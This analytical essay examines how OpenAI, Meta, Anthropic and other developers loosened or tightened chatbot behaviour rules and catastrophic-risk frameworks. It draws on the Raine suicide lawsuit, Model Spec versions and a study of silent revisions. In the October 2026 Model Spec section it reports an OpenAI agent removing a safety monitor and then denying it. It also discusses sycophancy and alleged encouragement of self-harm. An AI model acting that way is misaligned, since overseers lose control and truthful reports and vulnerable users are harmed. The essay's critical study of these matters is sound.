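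The memo announcing the December "code red" raises more doubt. In it, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should lead rankings such as LM Arena, according to Schechner and colleagues. Training on such signals had contributed to the trouble in April. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that training, and a spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

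There is little sign so far that the models got worse afterwards. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84% on the Model Spec test, slightly above GPT-5 Instant, although such a broad test could miss a rise in flattery. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from users who liked it. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, or perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, so the decision did little to slow the company's growth.

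### A missing test or pressure to grow

OpenAI's explanation is essentially that it lacked the right test. Two facts support this: the company withdrew HH within days, once it could see how the model behaved, and sycophancy also occurs in models from companies with different products and customers. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding of sycophancy in 38% of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

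User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in several model families at successive stages of training. The largest increase generally came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. But the study didn't examine HH, and OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift in April.

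But the missing test can't fully explain the launch, because the vibe check did produce a warning and OpenAI gave more weight to the user metrics. The gap in testing also reflects what the company had thought worth measuring. Since early 2023 it had tracked how often people used ChatGPT, but it didn't require a test for sycophancy before a launch, even though staff had discussed the risk "for a while."

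None of this shows that anyone knowingly traded users' safety for revenue. The people who chose HH may well have believed that users were better off with a version they preferred. That would be closer to Vaughan's theory than to the amoral calculator model. Evidence of narrower commercial pressure, such as a revenue target or a rival's launch date, is much stronger for October than for April.

A better test of the two explanations would be a model that raised retention but failed the new sycophancy check. OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-5, which flattered users less, and some wanted the old model back. OpenAI kept the safer model as the default for everyone but let paying customers return to GPT-4o.

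## Changes to the rules on how chatbots behave

OpenAI's written rule against flattery did not change when ChatGPT began flattering users in April 2025. In other cases, a company has rewritten the rule. Old versions often survive, so outsiders can compare the wording. The most important comparison is between versions of OpenAI's rule on suicide and self-harm, because the parents of a boy who died have told a court that the company loosened it to keep people talking to ChatGPT.

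### Three versions of the self-harm rule

OpenAI's behaviour guidelines for ChatGPT date from July 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company updated them that December. They were for the people who wrote and rated sample answers for training. The sample answer had to be a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", if a user requested certain kinds of "inappropriate content", including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".

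OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, covered self-harm with a firm rule and emotional distress with a default that users and outside developers could override. Under the rule, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the approved answer to someone asking for ways to die, it declined and suggested help. When people talked about their distress, the default was to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and stay in the conversation. One answer marked as wrong begins "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" and changes the subject.

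In February 2025 OpenAI kept both parts, rewrote the second at greater length, and put them under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations".

| Version | Someone asks for harmful content or help | Someone says they are suicidal | Ending the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse | No separate guidance in the published section | No separate guidance in the published section |
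| May 2024 | Refuse and suggest help | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources when applicable | "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Refuse and suggest help | Acknowledge their feelings; "when appropriate", gently encourage support and/or give crisis resources; always advise immediate help if the danger is imminent | "should never change or quit the conversation" |

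OpenAI's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm has the same wording in 2024 and 2025. The company weakened its instruction to encourage people in distress to seek support by adding that chatbots should do so gently and when appropriate. But it also strengthened the guidance by adding instructions to advise immediate help in an emergency and to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior".

OpenAI cited intellectual freedom and customisation to explain the February revision, and didn't mention self-harm. A silent revision is a change to what a rule requires that the company leaves out of its own account of the revision. The softer line about seeking support fits this definition, though it was a small edit in a complete rewrite, and OpenAI published the full text.

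OpenAI continued to move away from flat refusal. In February 2025, it wrote that some harmful instructions called for "refusal or extra caution". By October, it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives as much help as the safety limits allow, which may mean a partial or general answer.

### The Raine family's claim

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger and offered to draft a suicide note.

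The firm also alleges that ChatGPT originally had to refuse any discussion of suicide, but that OpenAI came to see refusals as an interruption that shortened people's time on the platform. By its account, OpenAI therefore dropped the refusal rule five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, and weakened the protection again two months before Adam died. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes the lawyer Jay Edelson calling this an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The amendment changed the family's case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. This gives the lawyers a reason to stress motive, although they may be right about it.

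Some of this account goes beyond what the documents show. The 2022 guidelines covered requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Someone who writes that they feel like dying hasn't asked for such content, so the guidelines don't clearly require a refusal. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) released only the portion of the guidelines on political and controversial topics. OpenAI may have had separate, unpublished instructions for users in distress.

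The May 2024 draft had no list called "disallowed content". OpenAI created one in the February 2025 version and left self-harm off it, while keeping the ban elsewhere, as Ostrovsky noted. The lawyers describe this as removing self-harm from the list. The lawyers also blame the rushed launch of GPT-4o for a rule against asking users to clarify their intent, but the May 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions. The rule against using them to decide whether to refuse appears in the February 2025 version, in a section on illicit behaviour.

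Edelson PC makes a better point about the tension between the instructions to stay in the conversation and not to enable harm. An assistant can follow both by declining a request and continuing to talk, as in OpenAI's own examples, so the firm's description of them as an unresolvable contradiction is too strong. But doing both is much harder over hundreds of messages with someone who keeps asking.

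After the February revision, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, according to the complaint. The number of messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold. Ostrovsky instead reports a tenfold rise in the *fraction* of conversations about self-harm. But if Adam went from 30 chats a day to 300, a tenfold rise in the number of such messages would leave their share about the same. Either figure is alarming, but neither can show that the new wording caused the rise. OpenAI's models don't change on the day it publishes a Model Spec, and a person whose illness is getting worse may use a chatbot more often whatever its rules are.

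The alleged conduct would also have broken the written rule in both versions of the Model Spec. If the allegations are true, part of the explanation must be how OpenAI trained and tested ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's response

On the day the family sued, OpenAI said in a statement, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." It also said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive, empathic language. If that is right, ChatGPT's practice changed more than a year before GPT-4o, and the 2024 wording mostly described existing practice.

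The May 2024 draft gives this some support. In it, OpenAI said it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts came from material it had used in training. So the draft can't have "reprogrammed" ChatGPT within five days, as the lawyers suggest it did. But if the change happened in early 2023, as OpenAI's dates indicate, it happened out of public view, and nobody outside the company knows who proposed it or why.

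OpenAI did not respond when Ostrovsky asked for comment on the amended complaint. In its formal answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, the company denied causing Adam's death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. These referrals suggest that the part of the rule about crisis resources often worked, but they also mean that the conversations continued even though ChatGPT had repeatedly encountered signs of danger.

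### Whether a chatbot should refuse to talk

The clinical case against chatbots flatly refusing to discuss suicide is fairly good. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found none in which asking about suicide led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts, though many people fear that asking will plant the idea. Crisis lines train their staff to ask directly and to listen. A person who confides in a chatbot and gets "I can't answer that" may take it as one more rejection, or go to a website with no safeguards.

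But those findings come from people questioning other people, usually in a short interview or a questionnaire. A crisis counsellor who stays on the line can judge how serious the danger is, pass the caller to a colleague or send an ambulance. ChatGPT could do none of this for Adam. In August 2025, OpenAI still did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy, and was exploring ways for ChatGPT to contact a friend or relative. A chatbot is also available all night, so it can take the place of people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

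The instruction never to quit depends on safeguards lasting as long as the conversation. In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" after many messages, and that ChatGPT might eventually give an answer it would have refused at the start. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's tests about self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, and 73.5% on newer tests with several rounds of conversation. The newer tests also used harder material, so length alone may not explain the drop. But a company that tells its assistant to stay in a conversation should at least test it in long ones, which the single-question tests did not do.

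### Erosion or recalibration

Only one of the two parts of the change, replacing a curt refusal with a supportive reply, looks like recalibration. It probably protects more people than it endangers, and there was evidence for it when OpenAI made the change. The written policy still protected someone who asks how to harm themselves as much as before, because the assistant still had to refuse.

Telling the assistant not to leave the conversation is harder to defend. It removed a possible stopping point, and OpenAI has published no evidence from the time that its models' safeguards could keep working over weeks of contact. Wanting users to feel heard is a good reason for a kind reply, but it would equally justify continuing indefinitely, and it sets no point at which a human must take over. In 2022, a group of psychiatrists would hardly have approved an assistant that talks to suicidal teenagers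 at any hour, never ends the conversation and can't alert anybody. This half of the change meets the test for erosion if the earlier practice included ending such conversations, which the published guidelines don't establish.

None of that depends on motive, and there is little public evidence about motive. The complaint alleges that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but it does so "on information and belief", meaning the lawyers believe this but don't claim first-hand knowledge. The timing fits a commercial motive, since OpenAI was competing with Google and about to launch a new model, but it could also be innocent, because companies often publish documentation shortly before a launch.

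The missing records include the training instructions from early 2023, the drafts of the self-harm section, comments from any clinicians who read them, and the results of any A/B test in which OpenAI compared refusals with supportive replies. A complaint that refusals shortened conversations would support the family, while a clinician's warning that refusals drove people away would support OpenAI. If both exist, a jury may have to decide which one persuaded the people who made the change.

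### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among those the petition covered. By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated lawsuits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. Classifying ChatGPT as a service would shield the company from the strict standards of product liability law.

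The cases could end without establishing why OpenAI changed the rule. Under strict product liability, the families would have to show that ChatGPT's design was defective and caused harm, whatever the company intended. Motive matters more for the size of the damages. A settlement could also keep the internal records private.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate complaints that share large passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to raise engagement. In Bernard and Hendrix's outline of the main charge, the evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from whistleblowers, other internal watchdogs and the company's own admissions.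 The outline describes no internal document about a change to the self-harm rule, but it is short, and the eight long complaints may contain material it omits.

### Meta's private standards

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document that Reuters reported on in August 2025, allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The staff who approved the document included the chief ethicist.

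Meta withdrew the romantic passages and called them errors, but the limit at age 13 makes that explanation harder to accept, because somebody had evidently considered where to set it. Meta also told Reuters that it hadn't revised some other passages the reporters had questioned, and it declined to share the new version, so outsiders can't check the whole correction.

Reuters found more direct evidence of commercial pressure in Meta's case than anyone has published about OpenAI's self-harm rule. Two people told Reuters for a related story that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious with AI companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on this. The claim comes from unnamed people and concerns chatbots in general, so it doesn't show that Zuckerberg knew of the passages about children.

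The case still can't be called erosion, because no earlier version of the rule is public. Meta might have started with a strict rule and relaxed it after complaints about boring chatbots, or the rule might have been this loose from the first draft. Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling fits what is known better than any theory of drift, because Meta told the public that it banned sexualised content involving children while its written instructions to staff allowed romantic roleplay with children.

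Within about two weeks of the report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to avoid inappropriate romantic conversation with them. Meta's approach to self-harm is close to the refusal that the Raine family accuses OpenAI of abandoning.

### Adult content

How OpenAI loosened its rule on adult content is much easier to trace, because the company announced most of the changes. In the May 2024 draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant not to produce material unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica, extreme gore and slurs. At the time, it said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. By February 2025, the Model Spec permitted erotica and gore in some circumstances, such as creative writing where they were appropriate.

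In October 2025 Altman went further and announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, but could now relax most of the restrictions because it had reduced the serious problems and had new tools. He presented the change as part of a principle of treating adults like adults.

The principle is reasonable, and many people would call the original ban prudish. Erotica for adults is legal in most countries, and a novelist who can't get help with a love scene has a fair complaint. If OpenAI could reliably tell adults from children, dropping the ban could be a correction to an overly strict rule. Judging that would require the error rate of its age checks and some measure of whether sexual conversations make vulnerable people more dependent on the chatbot, but Altman's announcement included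 neither.

Erotica could clearly make money for OpenAI. Two months earlier, an interviewer had asked Altman to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he replied that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Written erotica is milder than an avatar, but he evidently knew that sexual content could bring growth.

OpenAI then postponed the launch more than once, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The October announcement therefore does not belong on a list of loosened rules. The more permissive wording of February 2025 had already taken effect, but the larger change stalled, even though there was a growth case for it and the chief executive had publicly backed it.

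### Rules that became stricter

The February 2025 revision, which the Raine family's lawyers describe as a weakening, also contained OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, which was absent from the May 2024 draft. In that draft, one of the approved answers to a user who insists that the Earth is flat was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs", followed by a promise not to persuade. OpenAI would have had little reason to forbid flattery if it had edited its rules only to please users.

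OpenAI added more protections after the Raine lawsuit. In October 2025 it extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", under which the assistant must not encourage people to isolate themselves. This addresses one of the family's main allegations almost directly. OpenAI also made changes that needed no new rule, such as a system, described in OpenAI (2025), that sends conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

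The rules changed most for teenagers. OpenAI had specified one ideal behaviour for all users before it began adding protections for those it knew to be under 18. In September 2025, on the day Adam's father testified to a US Senate subcommittee, Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and the danger was imminent. That December, the company added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec, the first of which puts their safety ahead of other goals.

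These rules restrict a large group of enthusiastic users, so OpenAI probably loses some engagement. They also add the human intervention that the 2024 wording lacked. Whether they work depends on how well OpenAI can identify teenagers, because a 16-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's latest rewrite of its rules shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revision has strengthened or weakened a policy. The new version, published on 29 October 2026, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Under the new rules, the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

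*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down, and to report signs that it or its oversight has gone wrong. The model also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. These additions make the rules stricter, and they matter more now that OpenAI's models act on their own for hours. A week before publication, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI must have started such a long rewrite before that disclosure, but the new rules do address the problem.

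OpenAI, however, demoted a principle about controlling and communicating the side effects of the model's actions from root to user level, so a user can now switch it off. OpenAI listed the demotion in its changelog. Mowshowitz regretted the change but cited an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that little would change in practice because users could already do much the same. A separate root-level rule still requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test.

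OpenAI also removed most of its guidance on style, including the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious". Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. That may be true, but the deletion probably didn't reduce anyone's protection much, because it would have been hard to test whether a model loved humanity. Counting the deleted rules would exaggerate how much this revision loosened the document, since Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and the philosophy similar.

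### Why a list of loosened rules would mislead

OpenAI revises the Model Spec several times a year, so readers can find examples of whatever they are looking for. If a company loosened 20 rules and tightened 20 others of equal importance, a critic could list only the loosened rules and the company only the tightened ones, and both lists would be accurate. To compare versions fairly, a researcher has to choose the rules before looking at the changes, then follow each rule through every version.

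Counting the edits that weaken safety rules and those that strengthen them isn't enough, because some edits matter much more than others. The instruction never to leave a conversation with a suicidal person could outweigh a dozen improvements elsewhere. Section headings are also a poor guide to whether a rule has changed. In February 2025, OpenAI moved its self-harm rule to a gentler-sounding section but didn't change the wording of the ban.

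The reasons for the edits vary too, and some don't involve commercial metrics. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. But in March 2026, OpenAI listed what it had learned about "user preferences and needs" among the reasons the document had changed since 2024. Users' preferences can conflict with their needs, as they did for those who liked being flattered.

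The timing of the changes suggests a pattern, although a handful of cases can't establish it. OpenAI chose when to loosen its rules, and presented the looser rules as matters of freedom and usefulness. Most of the stricter rules came after a lawsuit, a news report or a visible failure, with the sycophancy rule the clearest exception. A company under commercial pressure might relax its rules until the harm becomes public, but the same pattern could come from a company that started with crude rules and could learn only from experience which were too weak.

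## Changes to the frameworks for catastrophic risk

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Seven of the twelve developers with a framework have released at least two versions. Zhu coded 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

Barkett and colleagues expected a company that is normalising risk to loosen the wording of its safety policies over time, with the changes following competitive events. Zhu measured the wording but did not examine whether changes followed such events.

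### Counting what a developer leaves out

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". The coder looks for each old commitment in the new version and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appear only in the new version count as additions. An edit that strengthens one part of a commitment and weakens another counts as a weakening.

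A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly they are obliged to act, what the developer will disclose, or what must happen after a test result. Rewording a commitment without changing its strength isn't material. Google DeepMind made a material change to its commitment on safety arguments. It once wrote that the argument for a model's safety "will be updated through red-teaming", in which testers attack the model. It later weakened this obligation by writing that such arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary".

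The coder then reads the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change counts as announced if a reader could learn from that account alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the topic but not the direction. Microsoft, for instance, changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". A change is silent if the account doesn't point to it at all.

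The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of this. The first version, a "beta" from December 2023, contained 41 commitments. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept nine of them without material change, weakened, removed or moved 30, and strengthened two. It also added ten new commitments, for a total of 42 material changes. In its twelve-item changelog, OpenAI fully announced 18 of these changes, partly announced 14 and omitted ten. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 57% (24/42) if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced (the strict rate), and 24% (10/42) if they are not (the lenient rate).

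One of the ten changes concerns outside scrutiny. In the beta version, OpenAI promised that when it released models it would "continue to enable external research and government access." The later version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and this change does not appear in the changelog.

### Mostly looser, and vaguer about it

Developers loosened existing commitments three times as often as they tightened them. In 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share is still 70% without the 54 changes that went in both directions, and it stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out.

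The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's April 2026 revision. Counting every addition as a tightening lowers the share of looser changes to 48%. Neither percentage measures the change in protection, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for dropping a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

In three of the 12 pairs, fewer than half of the changes were weakenings: Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026 (38%), Meta's of the same month (46%), and a small xAI revision (one of four changes). Meta's revision also loosened a central rule. Its old framework ruled out releasing any model that Meta rated high risk, but the new one allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. This change, which Meta announced, probably matters more than most of the 57 additions.

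xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the silent revision rates cover the other eight pairs. Those contain 392 material changes, additions included. Developers announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and left out 118, which gives a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers these to 49% and 20%.

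On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the changes are independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. The gap appears in seven of the eight pairs, the exception being Anthropic's October 2024 revision. Several pairs had only two to four strengthenings to compare.

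On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with developers mentioning the topic for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. But they were less likely to make the direction clear when they had loosened something. For example, Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 it dropped the figure, replaced the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

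Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines, which are copies with every edit marked, for five smaller revisions. Zhu found that one of these showed all five material changes, including two that were missing from the accompanying prose or described too vaguely there.

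Some edits did not come with a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but a narrower scope. The old text covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and Meta deleted the words "match or".

### How far to trust the figures

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and no human coded independently of Zhu. To test the results, Zhu had Claude repeat the work three times and gave a sample of 50 commitments to two other Claude models. These checks might miss a mistake that all Claude models share. Anthropic's revisions also account for 165 of the 392 changes, so a Claude model was often coding changes made by its own developer.

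The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

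The lenient rate is the least stable result. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the rows on which the coders disagreed, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes loosen a commitment held in every check. Nobody has made the same count for documents in aviation or banking, so it is unknown whether AI developers are unusually silent.

### Inattention or display

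Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. One is structural secrecy, which comes from the division of labour. The staff who write a changelog describe the revision by theme, as they understood it, and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why developers only partly announced a third of all the changes. But inattentive staff should miss tightened rules as often as loosened ones.

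Decoupling explains the imbalance better. A company that wants to look careful has a reason to advertise the protections it adds and say less about the ones it loosens. Zhu mentions a more innocent possibility, that the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures.

Decoupling usually means that an organization keeps strict written rules but ignores them in practice. These developers instead loosened the written rules, and their announcements made the rules look stricter than they were. Zhu's data don't cover revenue, users or release dates, so they can't show that commercial pressure caused the loosening or the developers' silence about it.

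A company can disclose a change without giving a good reason for it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They reported that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", and that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless developers publish changelogs and reasons. According to Zhu, they could compare versions for only the two developers that happened to revise their frameworks during the study. That is too few to show how often developers fail to justify a change.

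### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Stelling and colleagues also noticed that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow everyone's standards to fall together. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 and disclosed it in its changelog. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model that crosses one of OpenAI's two danger thresholds, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards.

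Under its own conditions, OpenAI must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards do little good if the same danger is available elsewhere. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, strict filters at OpenAI mostly inconvenience legitimate users, such as chemistry students. This argument is persuasive for risks from misuse, provided the rival's model is as capable.

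The argument is much weaker for a model that might cause a disaster by acting on its own. If each poorly guarded model has an independent 1% chance of doing so, five of them create a risk of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. Each new model adds nearly as much risk as the first, however careless the other developers have been.

If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the most careless company. The condition that they stay more protective than that company would prevent further reductions, but this limit depends on a rival's safeguards rather than on evidence about harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a related provision that lets it consider risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model.

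The clause lowers protection only if OpenAI uses it, and the company has promised to tell the public when it does. Before April 2025, though, OpenAI's written policy had no provision for relaxing its safeguards because a rival was reckless.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's central promise was to stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company has loosened that promise in at least two steps.

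| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind | Did its account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with interim measures approved by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | No |
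| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it has a significant lead over competitors | Yes |

In May 2025, Anthropic still said it would pause the training of a sufficiently capable model until its security was good enough, and delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if necessary. It dropped both commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

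Anthropic also added requirements. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances, though its models did not yet require outside review. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets public goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. The policy also describes the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt.

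The fullest defence of the changes is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), in which Holden Karnofsky gives his own views rather than Anthropic's. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one reader objected in the comments that people were ignoring the money he stood to gain from the company's success. His argument still has to be judged on its three premises.

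### If one company stops

Karnofsky's first premise is that a pause by one developer doesn't stop the others. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He adds that a bold gesture might work if the danger were obvious, but it isn't. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if Anthropic paused during this long period of doubt, politicians would think it was crying wolf.

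The pause might also have been very long. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at the next level of capability. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without a complete or nearly complete pause, potentially lasting years.

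This premise is plausible, but it implies only that one company can't make AI safe by pausing. A pause might still achieve something. Critics in the comment thread also object to treating political will as something Anthropic can't influence. One wrote that Anthropic could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone might be right in some future situation, but he objects to promising it in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify the right situation.

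In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

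The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company without a binding promise can still choose to stop. It also shows that slowing down alone is more plausible than he implied in February, when he wrote that no leading company would do so significantly because of a policy like this. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is much shorter than the years-long pause Karnofsky feared, and it is too early to know whether rivals will slow down too or use the time to catch up.

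### The pressure to find a model safe

The second premise is that a rigid threshold distorts the judgement of the people who apply it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky writes that this could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

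Few people inside AI developers have said as plainly as Karnofsky that the cost to the business affects safety decisions. He was arguing for a looser rule, so he had a reason to stress the pressure. But the admission is also awkward for a company's own adviser, and one would expect it from research on organisations. NASA's managers had a similar problem in 1983, when they waived the requirement for a backup seal and kept launching.

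Removing the penalty makes honesty easier, since people are more likely to write "this model is dangerous" if doing so doesn't halt the company. But the finding then has less effect, because the company doesn't have to act on it. Some of the pressure against writing it also remains, as a report that a model is dangerous could still alarm customers, regulators and shareholders.

Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and let someone with no stake in the outcome decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky wants outside review, but he thinks it is too experimental to require for most models yet. Suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees may be important donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

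He also objects more generally to strict rules. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash and encourage staff to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. That is a reasonable way to choose between safeguards, but it makes commercial cost part of the standard for judging a safety rule. A rule could become unreasonable by that standard simply because stopping had become more expensive.

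The old policy had some success. Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with weapons without something very like it, because the work needed cooperation from busy teams with other priorities. He thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, and that public goals can motivate staff without the threat of a pause. A critic in the comments doubted the success and estimated that someone could still get round the protections of basically any model with about ten hours of effort. The critic admitted spending only about five hours thinking about the question.

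### An honest text or an unkept promise

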